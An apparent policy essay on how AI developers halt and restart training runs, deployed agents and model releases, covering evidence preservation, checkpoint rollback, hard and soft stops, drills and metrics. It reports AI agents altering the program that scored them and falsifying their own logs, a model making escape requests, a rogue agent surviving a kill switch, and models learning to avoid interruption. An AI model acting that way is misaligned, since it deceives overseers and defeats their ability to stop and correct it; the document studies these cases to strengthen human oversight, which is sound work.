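The security analyst should save the model's current weights, its recent attempts at the tasks, the environment's disks, the program that scores the attempts, and the records from the network equipment. Wiping a faulty environment and starting again, as engineers often want to do, would destroy the evidence. The network records matter most, because a model may be able to tamper with the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July, OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs.

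The team should treat the saved weights as evidence and not restart training from them. In this example, network records show that the first request went out at 00:52, so the 01:40 checkpoint includes 48 minutes of training that may have rewarded the escape. The team should go back to the 00:40 checkpoint, even though this discards 93 minutes of computation instead of 33, and test whether that earlier model already tries the same thing.

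The developer should also discard the attempts that the halt interrupted. Perez cites work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that a model trained by reinforcement learning can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them or to seek them out. If an interrupted attempt counted as a failure, training might teach the model to hide its escapes.

The halt command should stop weight updates as well as the model's output. If it cuts off only the output, a reinforcement learning program could keep adjusting the weights using attempts it has already collected, and pre-training could continue because it does not need the engines that serve the output.

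#### How to restart

The law gives companies little help with these questions. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained what to preserve or when the system may resume.

Medical trials offer a better model. O'Brien and colleagues describe how several COVID-19 vaccine trials paused after a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and could recommend a full restart, a continued pause, or a slow restart with more testing. Regulators then reviewed its advice. A slow restart is also a useful option for an AI developer, whose safety committee could let the run resume without tools for the first day, or with a person watching every connection.

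After its September pause, OpenAI similarly resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. Such conditions let a company restart before it has solved the whole problem, but they tend to weaken over time unless the person who signs the restart also specifies what evidence would justify lifting them.

### Stopping agents that are already at work

An engineer who halts a training run usually knows where the run is, but an agent may be running in several services at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. With a register of these details, the engineer can see at once which permissions to revoke, and forgotten agents stop when they expire.

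The engineer then has to choose how abruptly to stop the system. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes the system's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which reduces its permissions or takes away its tools. If an agent is halfway through moving a customer's database, a hard stop might leave the records split between two places. The engineer could instead block the agent's outside connections and let it finish copying. If the agent is already bypassing restrictions, the engineer should use the hard stop and repair the database later.

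Before restarting, the team should search for copies, scheduled tasks and messages the agent left behind, and issue new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones. Otherwise the new agent could carry on where the old one stopped.

Written authority to stop a system is of limited use without the technical means to do it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. Among the incidents where a stop would have been possible, those involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked anyone with clear authority. These are public incidents, so the proportions inside an AI developer may be quite different.

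### Stopping a release

A halt before launch only requires the company to keep the model unreleased, so the first halt can last until the next working day instead of an hour. This gives the reviewer time to consult people who may be asleep when the halt begins. The restart case is the evidence that was missing at the release time-out, and the people who took part in the time-out should confirm it.

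After a launch, customers may come to harm, so named holders should make the decision, and they need to be able to act quickly. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

O'Brien and colleagues separate containing the problem from fixing it. The holder might first block one user or switch off one feature while engineers look for the cause. If the company has to withdraw the whole model, it should contact safety-critical customers first so they can switch to their fallback systems. Its contracts should allow for such interruptions, because a promise of uninterrupted service would pressure the company to restore a dangerous model.

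Service should return gradually. Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn models in stages, after training a filter that blocked the method people had used to get round the safeguards. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for restoring it, and ideally want outside testers to check the repair. If no repair is good enough, the company should withdraw the model permanently.

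### Staff who see only part of a project

AI developers keep many projects secret even from their own employees. A contractor who maintains the network may see strange traffic without knowing, or being allowed to know, which run produces it. The contractor should be able to halt "whatever is contacting this address" and have the shutdown system find the job. Hastings-Woodhouse would also open her dissent channel to contractors, because many people on a government project would not be government employees.

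Other people, like the researcher with the puzzling hacking test and the security team with its odd log, have evidence that would not justify a halt by itself. They should send their requests to the same reviewer, who can see every project's records and notice that the pieces of evidence are related. If each team has its own reviewer, the evidence will still be divided, but among reviewers.

Secrecy makes it harder to give these people a proper answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company classify the contents of a record but never its existence. The reviewer could then tell the contractor who had checked the traffic and when, without revealing what the run was for, and the contractor could appeal to someone with access to the project. Without an appeal, the company could dismiss almost any warning by saying "you don't know the whole picture".

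### Drills

In an essay about leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on safety transparency, David Robinson mentioned a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A company should test its kill switch in drills so that it finds any faults before a real emergency.

Hastings-Woodhouse models her drills on CRITIC, a US government system for getting urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still practises with simulated messages, which it aims to deliver in under ten minutes.

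As a drill, an AI developer could have the engineer on duty halt a real training run once a month without warning the reviewer. The drill should include the restart, because a company that has never resumed from a checkpoint under pressure does not know how long resuming takes. It should also cover difficult cases, such as a reviewer who does not answer, a run that nobody has registered, or an executive who phones to demand that the work continue.

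Control Room has not yet publicly passed the independently observed test that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for the system, and no figures on how often anyone has used it or how many interventions followed a false alert.

### Is the power real?

The number of stops is a poor guide, because a company with none might have excellent engineering or frightened staff, and frequent stops might reflect alert staff or badly built environments. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest measuring the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment somebody understands it, which was about two months in the Hugging Face case. A developer could record this for every incident, along with the time from the first sign to the halt and from the halt to the reviewer's finding.

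The developer should also record who calls each stop. If junior staff make up 70% of the people entitled to stop a run but call only 5% of the stops, they probably do not believe they are allowed to. The developer should check the figures for contractors and night shifts in the same way.

Every override needs a record of the executive's name, the time, the engineer's concern and the written answer to it. A year later, someone outside the executive's chain of command should review the outcome. Nine good outcomes out of ten would not prove that the overrides were sensible, since most ignored hazards do no damage. The reviewer should judge whether each answer was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. If most of the answers mention only the schedule, executives are treating the override as a formality.

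Companies will try to improve any number that outsiders watch. A developer could shorten its reported response times by measuring from the alert instead of from the first log entry. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the supervisor keep the raw logs and publish any change in how the company calculates its figures.

The simplest test is to have an outsider choose twenty engineers at random each quarter and ask how they would stop the run they are working on, and what happened to the last person who stopped one. If half say they would call their manager first, they do not expect to use their authority to stop a run themselves.
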